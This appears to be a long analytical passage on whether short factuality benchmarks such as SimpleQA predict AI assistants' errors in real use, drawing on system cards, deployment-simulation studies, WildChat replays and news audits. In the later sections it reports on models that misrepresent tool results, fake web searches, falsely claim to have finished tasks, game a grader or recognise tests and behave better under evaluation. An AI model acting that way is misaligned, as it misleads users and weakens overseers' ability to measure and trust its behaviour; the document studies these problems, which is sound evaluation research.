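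OpenAI's chart leaves out the mini models, although the change from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini was by far the largest on SimpleQA and came entirely from abstaining more often. Error counts for those two models would have shown whether such a change also appears in real conversations.

The SimpleQA error rate looks better for ranking models. It correlates .86 with the share of false claims and .77 with the share of responses containing a major error. But with only four models, the 95% interval around .86 runs from −.57 to .997. The correlation with false claims also falls to .41 without gpt-5-thinking, which was best on every error measure.

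A buyer who relied on SimpleQA accuracy could have chosen a model that makes more major errors in conversation. o3's accuracy on SimpleQA was 8 percentage points higher than gpt-5-main's, and its error rate was almost the same, but in conversations nearly twice as many of its responses contained a major error. Across the four models, accuracy correlates only −.50 with false claims.

The table also allows two comparisons between a model and its successor.

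| Change | Wrong on SimpleQA | False claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to gpt-5-main | −10% | −26% | −44% |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking | −13% | −65% | −78% |

SimpleQA correctly showed an improvement both times but greatly understated its size. The two improvements also looked about equal on SimpleQA, although false claims fell two and a half times as much in one case as in the other.

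Making fewer claims may have helped gpt-5-main improve, but it doesn't fully explain either successor's improvement. Based on the published figures, GPT-4o made about 7.8 claims per response and gpt-5-main about 6.5, with fewer correct claims as well. gpt-5-thinking made nearly as many correct claims as o3, but only about 0.3 false claims per response, compared with about 1.1 for o3.

### Browsing is only part of the explanation

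SimpleQA tested the models' memory, but in the conversations they could look things up. OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models to browse more effectively, and a closed-book test can't detect that improvement. The two measures also differ in answer length and question difficulty, so the table alone can't show why SimpleQA understated the change.

OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking and o3 on FActScore's biographies and both parts of LongFact, with and without browsing. o3 also served as the grader. It listed the factual claims in each response, then checked them on the web in batches of ten, marking each one true, false or unsure. On every test, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, both with and without browsing.

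That is a fall of more than 80% in long answers written from memory, compared with 13% on SimpleQA, so better browsing can't be the only reason SimpleQA showed so little of the improvement. A likelier reason is that OpenAI had worked particularly on open-ended requests for facts, which LongFact and FActScore resemble much more than SimpleQA does. LongFact's topics are also well documented, so a model that stops making up details still has plenty of true ones to include.

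(One oddity is that o3 graded its own answers. If it was lenient with them, its error rate would be too low and the real improvement even larger.)

Separating the causes properly would take a small experiment. OpenAI could run all four models on the production prompts without browsing and on SimpleQA with browsing, then see which of the two differences in the first table shrinks.

### Three figures for GPT-5.5

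The results for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, are harder to reconcile. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of about 86% on AA-Omniscience. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, and its responses contained an error 3% less often.

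All three figures can be right. The 86% covers only the questions that GPT-5.5 failed to answer fully correctly, where it usually guessed. It also describes a single model, while OpenAI's figures measure changes from the previous model. Errors could have fallen between the two models even if the hallucination rate had risen. Suppose the older model answered 45% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 80% of the rest, and the newer one answered 55% correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of the rest. Wrong answers would then fall from 44% to 39% of all questions.

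GPT-5.5's share of false claims was 23% lower than GPT-5.4's, but its share of responses containing an error was only 3% lower. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 tending to make more claims per response. As an illustration, assume that GPT-5.4 made ten claims per response, that 10% of them were false, and that errors were independent. If GPT-5.5 then cut the false share by 23% but made about 12.5 claims per response, the share of responses containing an error would fall by only 3%.

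In this example, "23% more likely to be factually correct" means 23% fewer false claims. Read literally, it means that the share of correct claims was 1.23 times as high. If 70% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, 86% of GPT-5.5's would be, and the share of false claims would fall by more than half. The literal reading requires that at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims were false, which is possible in conversations chosen for their errors.

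The 3% figure matters more to someone who will act on a whole answer, such as a patient reading about a drug. Someone who wants as many correct facts as possible and will check them gains more from GPT-5.5. The 86% figure is a useful warning for buyers whose work reaches the edge of what the model knows, where they can expect it to guess. AA-Omniscience doesn't measure how often ordinary users reach that edge.

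OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 for deceptive behaviour on prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, and the rate of fabricated facts appeared to rise. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms, perhaps more for one model than for the other. For example, removing a name could make a true statement look invented. The clearest improvement was in the least typical conversations, and the evidence on whether GPT-5.5 improved in ordinary use is mixed.

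### What flagged conversations measure

Conversations flagged by users are an attractive criterion because the errors in them really happened and bothered someone, but they aren't typical. OpenAI says in its card for GPT-6 Astra that it expects error rates on flagged conversations to be much higher than the true rates in production.

Conversations flagged by users can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each make errors on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 50 of these prompts are the same. Users of the old model flag its 100 errors. When OpenAI tests both models on those conversations, the old one fails on all 100 and the new one on 50, so errors appear to have halved even though the models are equally reliable. SimpleQA's difficulty filter, which also relied on errors by older OpenAI models, could have a similar effect. The bias should be smaller if most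 of the flagged answers came from models older than both models being compared.

Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has reported for these conversations both whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the error that the user flagged. The second measure is more exposed to this bias, because a model can do well on it by making different mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated flagged errors significantly less often. This is roughly what one would expect if Sol had replaced some old errors with new ones, although it may also have fixed the errors that users were most likely to notice.

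OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a faster model and uses a broader selection of prompts. Besides the flagged conversations, it includes a set representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations and a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI says it designed these sets to give a sensitive signal for research, and that the error rates don't reflect how common errors are in production. For a hospital or law firm, the set of difficult questions may still be a better guide than a random sample of ChatGPT use, most of which would be unrelated to its work.

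### Releases since GPT-5.5

OpenAI has continued to run some form of this evaluation. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its August update to two models, again used all three sets of prompts, while the September card for GPT-6 Astra used only the flagged conversations. Where OpenAI published no number in the text, the table gives its description of the change.

| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Change in factual errors |
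|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | All three sets | Significant improvement, especially on high-stakes questions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | Flagged | Slightly fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | About 60% fewer on each |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | Over 60% fewer on high-stakes questions, about 30% fewer on the others |
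| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged | Substantially fewer |

Luna, the smaller of the two August models, improved about as much as Sol on high-stakes questions but only half as much on the other two sets. No single score on a short test could predict both results. If improvement differs this much between medical and general questions, a buyer has to decide which conversations matter before asking whether a benchmark predicts errors in them.

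The two rows for Sol compare different versions of the model with different baselines, so their figures need not agree. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI runs at low reasoning effort, is easier to beat than GPT-5.5 itself. The improvement for GPT-6 Astra was also largest at very low reasoning settings. Multiplying the changes in the table to estimate total progress would therefore give a meaningless figure.

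OpenAI still included a section on flagged conversations in its October cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

The hallucination sections of the 2026 cards from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra contain no SimpleQA results, so they can't extend the four-model comparison from GPT-5.

Even the older figures don't fit together. Aigazine, an online news site, reports numbers from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

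| Model, with reasoning | False claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in the August 2025 card | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5, in the December 2025 update | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1, in the December 2025 update | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2, in the December 2025 update | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between August and December, GPT-5's reported rate of false claims fell by three quarters, while its reported rate of faulty responses rose by half. OpenAI warns that results for older models may vary slightly from those at launch, but these changes are much larger. The prompts, the grader or the definition of an error had probably changed. Comparing GPT-5's 4.5% from August with GPT-5.2's 0.8% from December gives an 82% fall in the rate of false claims, but the fall is only 27% when both figures are from December.

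So a developer's error count on sampled conversations is most useful for comparing models within one card. It doesn't establish how often ChatGPT is wrong. The December figures also show that a newer model isn't always better, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

### How reliable is the grader?

To check the grader it used for GPT-5, OpenAI had people judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be better than the people at finding real errors. This is plausible, since SAFE was also right in most of the disagreements with human annotators that its developers examined, but OpenAI was judging its own grader.

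The 75% agreement between the grader and the people is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the claims. If each had marked 10% of claims false at random, they would have agreed on 82%. If the grader had marked 10% false and the people fewer, they could have disagreed on at most 20%. They actually disagreed on 25%, which suggests that OpenAI's sample contained more doubtful claims than ordinary answers do. If both had marked half the claims false, chance agreement would have been 50%, and 75% would have been a moderately good result.

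The effect of grading mistakes on a comparison between two models depends on the kind of mistake. If the grader missed a fifth of each model's false claims, both measured error rates would be too low, but the true fall from o3 to gpt-5-thinking would still be 65%. If the grader instead caught every false claim but wrongly rejected 3% of each model's true ones, the true error rates would be about 10% for o3 and 1.5% for gpt-5-thinking, a fall of 85%.

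More worryingly, a model may learn what the grader accepts. For sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, OpenAI scored responses to production-like conversations and used the scores as a training reward. It doesn't say whether it did the same for factual errors. If it did, some of the improvement on the production prompts could come from the model replacing errors that the grader detects with errors that it can't. Checking a sample of gpt-5-thinking's answers with people who had more time, and with a grader from another developer, would show how much of the improvement came from this.

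### From selected prompts to live traffic

The GPT-5 error counts come from responses to sampled prompts, under conditions that differ slightly from those of a live service. OpenAI has published two comparisons relevant to how much this difference matters, though neither concerns factual errors.

On a fixed set of messages resembling production traffic, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early tests with real users, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The offline test therefore roughly predicted the size of the change in real use, which SimpleQA did not do for factual errors.

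The other comparison went less well. In simulated conversations designed to be difficult, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. The simulation may have exaggerated the problem, or the online test may have been too small to detect a rare one. (OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 had already used a more systematic way to forecast behaviour after release, known as deployment simulation.)

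These two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that prompts resembling real use predict changes in real-use errors better than prompts chosen to be hard do. SimpleQA's questions are both hard and unlike most of what users ask.

### Developers as their own examiners

All of these counts come from OpenAI, which sells the models, and outsiders can't repeat them because the conversations are private. OpenAI has published some unflattering results, including the 3% figure for GPT-5.5 and the apparent rise in fabricated facts, but it chooses the prompts, the older model for comparison and the results that go in the text.

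Such figures can change soon after they are published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The announcement first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By late afternoon the rates were 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening the original figures were back. The temporary figures made Astra's rate 79% lower than Sol's, compared with 66% lower in the original.

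OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. That noise is as large as the 4.2% rate itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card gives hardly any details of this test and omits the number of items. With 500 items, chance could just barely explain a drop from 4.2% to 2%, but with 5,000, it would be a very unlikely explanation.

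This benchmark probably measures misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, rather than ordinary factual errors. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it under alignment and describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of such claims. It also says that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do, which matches the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2%. A model would fail such a test if it claimed it could send an email when it had no email tool, but not if it got the date of a battle wrong. The 4.2% is therefore probably not the share of false statements in Astra's answers.

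Figures from other developers don't show how often their models make errors in real conversations either. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests separately for factual hallucinations and for hallucinations about the input, and this model did better than any earlier Claude on nearly every measure of honesty. Google's results on SimpleQA Verified and FACTS come from benchmarks rather than samples of users' conversations with Gemini. Even if all three companies published error counts on their own traffic, buyers couldn't use the counts to rank the models, because each company would have its own users, grader and definition of an error. A fair ranking would need one sample of real requests, sent to every company's models and marked by a grader that none of the companies controls.

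## Forecasts checked against real use after release

OpenAI published its GPT-5 error counts alongside the SimpleQA scores, so comparing them is a concurrent study. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a predictive study at OpenAI, which checked forecasts for GPT-5.4 against production traffic. Such studies of language models are rare.

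None of the methods compared in the study was a short factuality test, so it can't show whether SimpleQA predicts errors in real use. It shows how well a much closer imitation of real use predicts those errors.

### How deployment simulation works

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form. OpenAI keeps the conversation through the third question, deletes GPT-5.2's reply to it, and has the unreleased GPT-5.4 write a new one. A grading model then checks the new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI repeats this on a random sample of conversations to forecast how often each kind will occur after release. If 25 of 100,000 new replies are hateful, GPT-5.4 should produce hateful replies to real users at about that rate. After release, the same grader checks GPT-5.4's replies to real users, so OpenAI can compare the forecast with the actual rate.

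Eleven of the categories cover disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment and advice on violent crime. The other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

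The data exclude business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and every conversation with an attached file. They therefore include no questions about an uploaded lease or contract, which are the most important kind for many buyers.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are prompts from real use selected because earlier models had responded badly to them. SimpleQA's questions were also chosen for difficulty. The researchers converted scores on the Challenging Prompts into rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. The other forecast was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had.

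### Which way the rates moved

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The table covers the nine categories that have Challenging Prompts, across three changes of model.

| Changes counted | Number | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| Real rate changed at least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
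| The same, without extremism | 10 | 9 | 7 |

The last row matters because three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties. No model gave an unsafe response to the extremism prompts, so the scores couldn't predict a change in either direction. Counting a tie as a miss is fair to someone who needs a forecast, and it shows how a test can fail to predict changes when it becomes too easy. But where both methods made a prediction, the simulation was ahead by only two cases, both about violent wrongdoing.

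### How often the behaviour occurred

Predicting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories, about what chance would give, and its average score was slightly worse. Based on the published rates, the median forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 with either method.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. It beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, this way of dividing the categories favours the simulation, because the no-change assumption is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. Nobody knows before a release which categories will fall into which group.

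The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, where a faithful simulation should reproduce the real rates. The largest errors mostly remained, so they came from differences between the simulated system and the live one, rather than from users asking GPT-5.4 different things. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies was responsible, and they have since changed it. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error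 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The real rates used to check the forecasts were also unstable. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI adjusted its models' instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. The real rates for GPT-5.4 come from only two weeks of use, and a different two weeks might have given somewhat different results.

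### Corrections after registration

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers filed them in advance. They filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed the main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

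After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One was in the rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, and fixing it made that method more accurate. The other was a copying error in the registered GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, which should have been 267.7 per 100,000 replies, not 74. The table shows the results at each stage. Each *p* is the probability of an average result at least this favourable to the simulation if neither method were really better.

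| Version | Closer than no change | *p* | Closer than Challenging Prompts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | .64 | 7 of 9 | .13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | .20 | 8 of 9 | .006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | .66 | 6 of 9 | .047 |

Both corrections weakened the case for the simulation, and the researchers published all three versions. They warn against treating the final advantage over Challenging Prompts as confirmed, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts filed before release didn't convincingly beat either alternative.

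The copying error had a large effect because of how the study scores forecasts. If a behaviour occurs in *K* of *N* replies and the forecast rate is *p*, the penalty per reply is

$$-\frac{K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

A forecast gets a larger penalty when it gave the observed count a lower probability, and common behaviours affect the average far more than rare ones. For fabricated facts, the no-change assumption would have been off by a factor of 4.4 with the wrong figure of 74. With the right figure, it was off by a factor of 1.2, while the simulation was off by a factor of 2.5. The no-change assumption has the better average only because of this category, without which the simulation would have been slightly ahead.

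OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison with the real rates infeasible. When OpenAI used the newer simulation to test GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This test measures how closely the simulation reproduces the live system, which is only part of forecasting a new model.

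### What the correlation of .91 means

Across three releases and 20 categories of misbehaviour, the forecast and real rates correlate at .91 on a logarithmic scale. These 60 cases come from only three models, so the figure is not comparable to a validity coefficient calculated across many models. The real rates also differ widely between categories. GPT-5.4's range from 2.2 per 100,000 replies, for reasoning that it is being tested, to 322.3 for fabricated facts. With a range this wide, any forecast that puts the common and rare behaviours in roughly the right order will have a high correlation.

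One way to remove this effect is to correlate changes instead of rates. For each category, the forecast change and the real change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 are

$$\ln\frac{\text{forecast rate}}{\text{GPT-5.2 rate}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\ln\frac{\text{real GPT-5.4 rate}}{\text{GPT-5.2 rate}}$$

Williams and colleagues publish all the rates needed for GPT-5.4, and the results are very different.

| Compared across the 20 categories | Correlation, log scale |
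|---|---|
| Forecast rate and real rate | .88 |
| GPT-5.2's rate and GPT-5.4's real rate | .87 |
| Forecast change and real change | .39 |

Reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives almost the same correlation as the simulation, so most of the .88 reflects which behaviours are generally common. The correlation between the changes is .39, with a 95% interval from −.06 to .71, and it rises to .73 without the calculator hacking category. But both changes are measured from the same GPT-5.2 rate, so chance error in that rate moves them in the same direction and makes the correlation too high. The simulation probably contains useful information about change, but much less than .91 suggests.

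### What counts as a fabricated fact

Three of the 20 categories are close to the subject of factual errors. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | The model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates that it isn't | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | The model presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
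| Lying about tools | The model misstates what a tool returned, or invents results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The simulation's clearest success was predicting that lying about tools would triple. It did worse on the other two behaviors. Compared with GPT-5.2's real rates, fabricated facts rose by a fifth, although the simulation implied they would fall by half. Concealed uncertainty hardly changed, but the simulation implied a 39% rise.

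GPT-5.2's rate of 267.7 per 100,000 means that about 0.27% of its replies contained a fabricated fact. In the December 2025 figures discussed in the previous section, 5.8% of its responses contained a major factual error, about 22 times the fabrication rate. The definition of fabrication can explain most of a gap like this, because it covers only errors where the model's reasoning shows that it knew better. A model that sincerely gets the date of a battle wrong has made a factual error but hasn't fabricated a fact.

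Suppose a model makes a major error in 5.8% of its responses, and in one of every 22 of those its reasoning shows that the claim is false. Its fabricated-facts rate is then about 0.26%. If the developer halved only the other errors, the share of responses with a major error would fall to about 3%, but the fabricated-facts rate wouldn't change. The fabricated-facts rate is therefore a very poor criterion for factual errors, because it counts only those that the model's reasoning shows to be false.

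The denominators may also differ. The fabricated-facts rate covers all sampled replies, including poems and answers to "thank you", whereas the prompts behind the 5.8% may have called for more facts. OpenAI also reports in its July card that the grader for fabricated facts has lower precision, which means that more of the cases it flags are false alarms. OpenAI had already suspected that false alarms were behind the apparent rise for GPT-5.5.

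Guessing on SimpleQA corresponds more closely to concealed uncertainty. A reply conceals uncertainty if, for example, the model's reasoning gives 2010 as the probable year someone won an award but its answer gives the year without any doubt, whether or not the year is right. Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty together account for at most 0.51% of GPT-5.2's replies. Most factual errors in use are probably of kinds that these categories were not meant to count.

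Relying on the model's reasoning also makes it harder to compare models over time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A grader that relies on this reasoning could therefore find fewer fabricated facts in a newer model even if the model fabricates just as many.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can replay public ChatGPT conversations, though not private ones. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

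Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations. For a given kind of misbehaviour, the results correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would do better in real use, compared with 50% for guessing. If both sets of rates followed a normal distribution, this accuracy would correspond to a correlation of about .42. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

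Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models by adding o3 and GPT-5. They report a correlation of .65 with all categories and models pooled, which has the same weakness as the .91. More usefully, they ranked the five models within each category, and the rankings from WildChat and from real use had an average correlation of .57 across 18 categories. This is close to what a buyer wants to know, but all five models come from OpenAI and the behaviours are mostly unrelated to factual accuracy.

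Fabricated facts is one of the six categories that WildChat predicts worst. Sheahan and Carroll group these six as the most connected with tools and multi-step work, and prediction errors for the group were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat contains little such work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

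Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Researchers counting factual errors could avoid this problem by checking each reply's claims against outside sources, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

WildChat allows comparisons between developers. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios, and their rankings on the two tests correlated at .97. This is evidence that the tests measure something similar (convergent validity), not that either predicts behaviour in real use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may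 reflect the general quality of the models.

### Models that recognise a test

Replayed real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from a real user or an evaluation. They separately checked for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model's work.

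| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test | Contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, a private question set | 98.9% | 0.8% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |

GPT-5.2 seems to have relied mainly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the chatbot or getting help with school assignments. SimpleQA wasn't part of the experiment, but its questions are so quiz-like that GPT-5.2 would probably recognise them as a test too.

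A model may be able to identify a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. On the two question-answering tests, GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about how its answers would be graded. The effect of test awareness on results is much better documented for alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that it has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research found reasoning about grading in 48% of samples and concluded that GPT-5 might behave better in those tests than in deployment. GPT-6 Astra mentions being tested more often than its predecessor, and the news site Transformer quotes Apollo as saying that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment.

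If a model recognizes that it is taking a short factuality test, this should affect abstention more than accuracy. Recognizing the test doesn't help the model recall the winner of an obscure award, but it can change whether the model guesses. Epoch AI almost eliminated abstention on SimpleQA Verified by adding an instruction to guess. A model that inferred from the format that wrong answers carry no penalty might guess more on the test than in real use, while one that treated the questions as a test of honesty might guess less.

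## Field audits in journalism, law and medicine

OpenAI's error counts and forecasts depend on conversations that only OpenAI can see. Outsiders can instead test a finished product, with its default search tools and settings, and have specialists grade its answers. These audits come closer to measuring errors in real use than a second benchmark does. Hardly any include a short factuality test, so comparing audit results with benchmark scores usually requires finding a published score for the same model.

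### News: false statements and faulty sources

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) produced with the BBC, reports a test of the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants 30 questions about current affairs, such as who the pope was and how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. The questions came from real audience searches and were not chosen for difficulty. The 271 journalists who rated the 2,709 answers did not know which assistant had written each one. They counted an accuracy problem as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

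By this standard, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. The most common fault was sourcing, such as citing a page that didn't contain the claim or giving no source, so the 45% is not a rate of false statements. The counts in the study's appendix make it possible to separate sourcing faults from false statements. The last column leaves out misquotations, which the journalists rated in a separate question.

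| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest significant factual errors. Its 6-point lead over ChatGPT on accuracy is about three standard errors if the answers are independent. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because each assistant answered the same 30 questions in different languages.

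Many of Gemini's answers attributed a claim to a broadcaster such as Radio France without linking to any of its pages. The EBU suspects that the prompts encouraged this, since each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few ordinary users would add such a request, so the 72% figure may be too high for everyday use.

Only two of the four assistants can be matched to SimpleQA scores, because the study names the models behind ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Gemini (Gemini 2.5 Flash) but not those behind Copilot and Perplexity. Without search, GPT-4o got 38% to 44% of SimpleQA right in OpenAI's published tests, and Google reported 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. SimpleQA accuracy ranked the two models incorrectly for factual errors about the news but correctly for sourcing. With only one pair of models, either result could easily be due to chance, and the settings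 match poorly because both assistants could search the web.

OpenAI's own error count is closer to the journalists' count. OpenAI found a major error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses to production prompts with browsing on, and the journalists found a significant factual error in 19.9% of ChatGPT's answers. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since the questions, graders and definitions all differ, but it offers some reassurance that neither count is far wrong.

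Out-of-date information was one of the most common factual errors. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death. SimpleQA can't detect this kind of error because its answers never change. The assistants did best on the news questions most like SimpleQA's. 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake.

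The assistants also refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, so abstention, which explains much of the variation on SimpleQA, had almost no effect on the results. Refusals had been more common a year earlier. NewsGuard, which tests chatbots on false claims in circulation, found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the share of responses containing false claims rose from 18% to 35% over the same period. Among questions the chatbots answered, the share rose less, from about 26% to 35%.

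The BBC had run an earlier version of the study in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison for its own questions. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31% to 25%, and that drop could be chance, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. Gemini accounted for much of the improvement in accuracy, while ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o both times, showed none.

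### News audits in 2026

In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting its 45% figure (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), so evidence on newer models comes from other groups. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 2,100 factual questions drawn from same-day BBC reports over two weeks in February. The best systems got over 90% right on multiple-choice questions, but lost 11–13% when they had to write the answer themselves. A system on 90% would fall to between 77% and 80%, so its error rate would at least double with the same facts and search tools.

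The marking depended on treating the BBC's report as correct. In an example from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant mariners as 7%. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10–12%, and answered 10%. The chatbot failed to find the right report, but a user who only wanted a rough figure might not call its answer false.

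Other audits combine several faults in one headline figure, as the EBU did. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, had experts judge 12,542 answers from four chatbots. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a material flaw in 90% of answers about the US midterm elections, counting factual errors, partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers had a factual error. More than half of the election answers were therefore flawed only because of bias or choice of sources.

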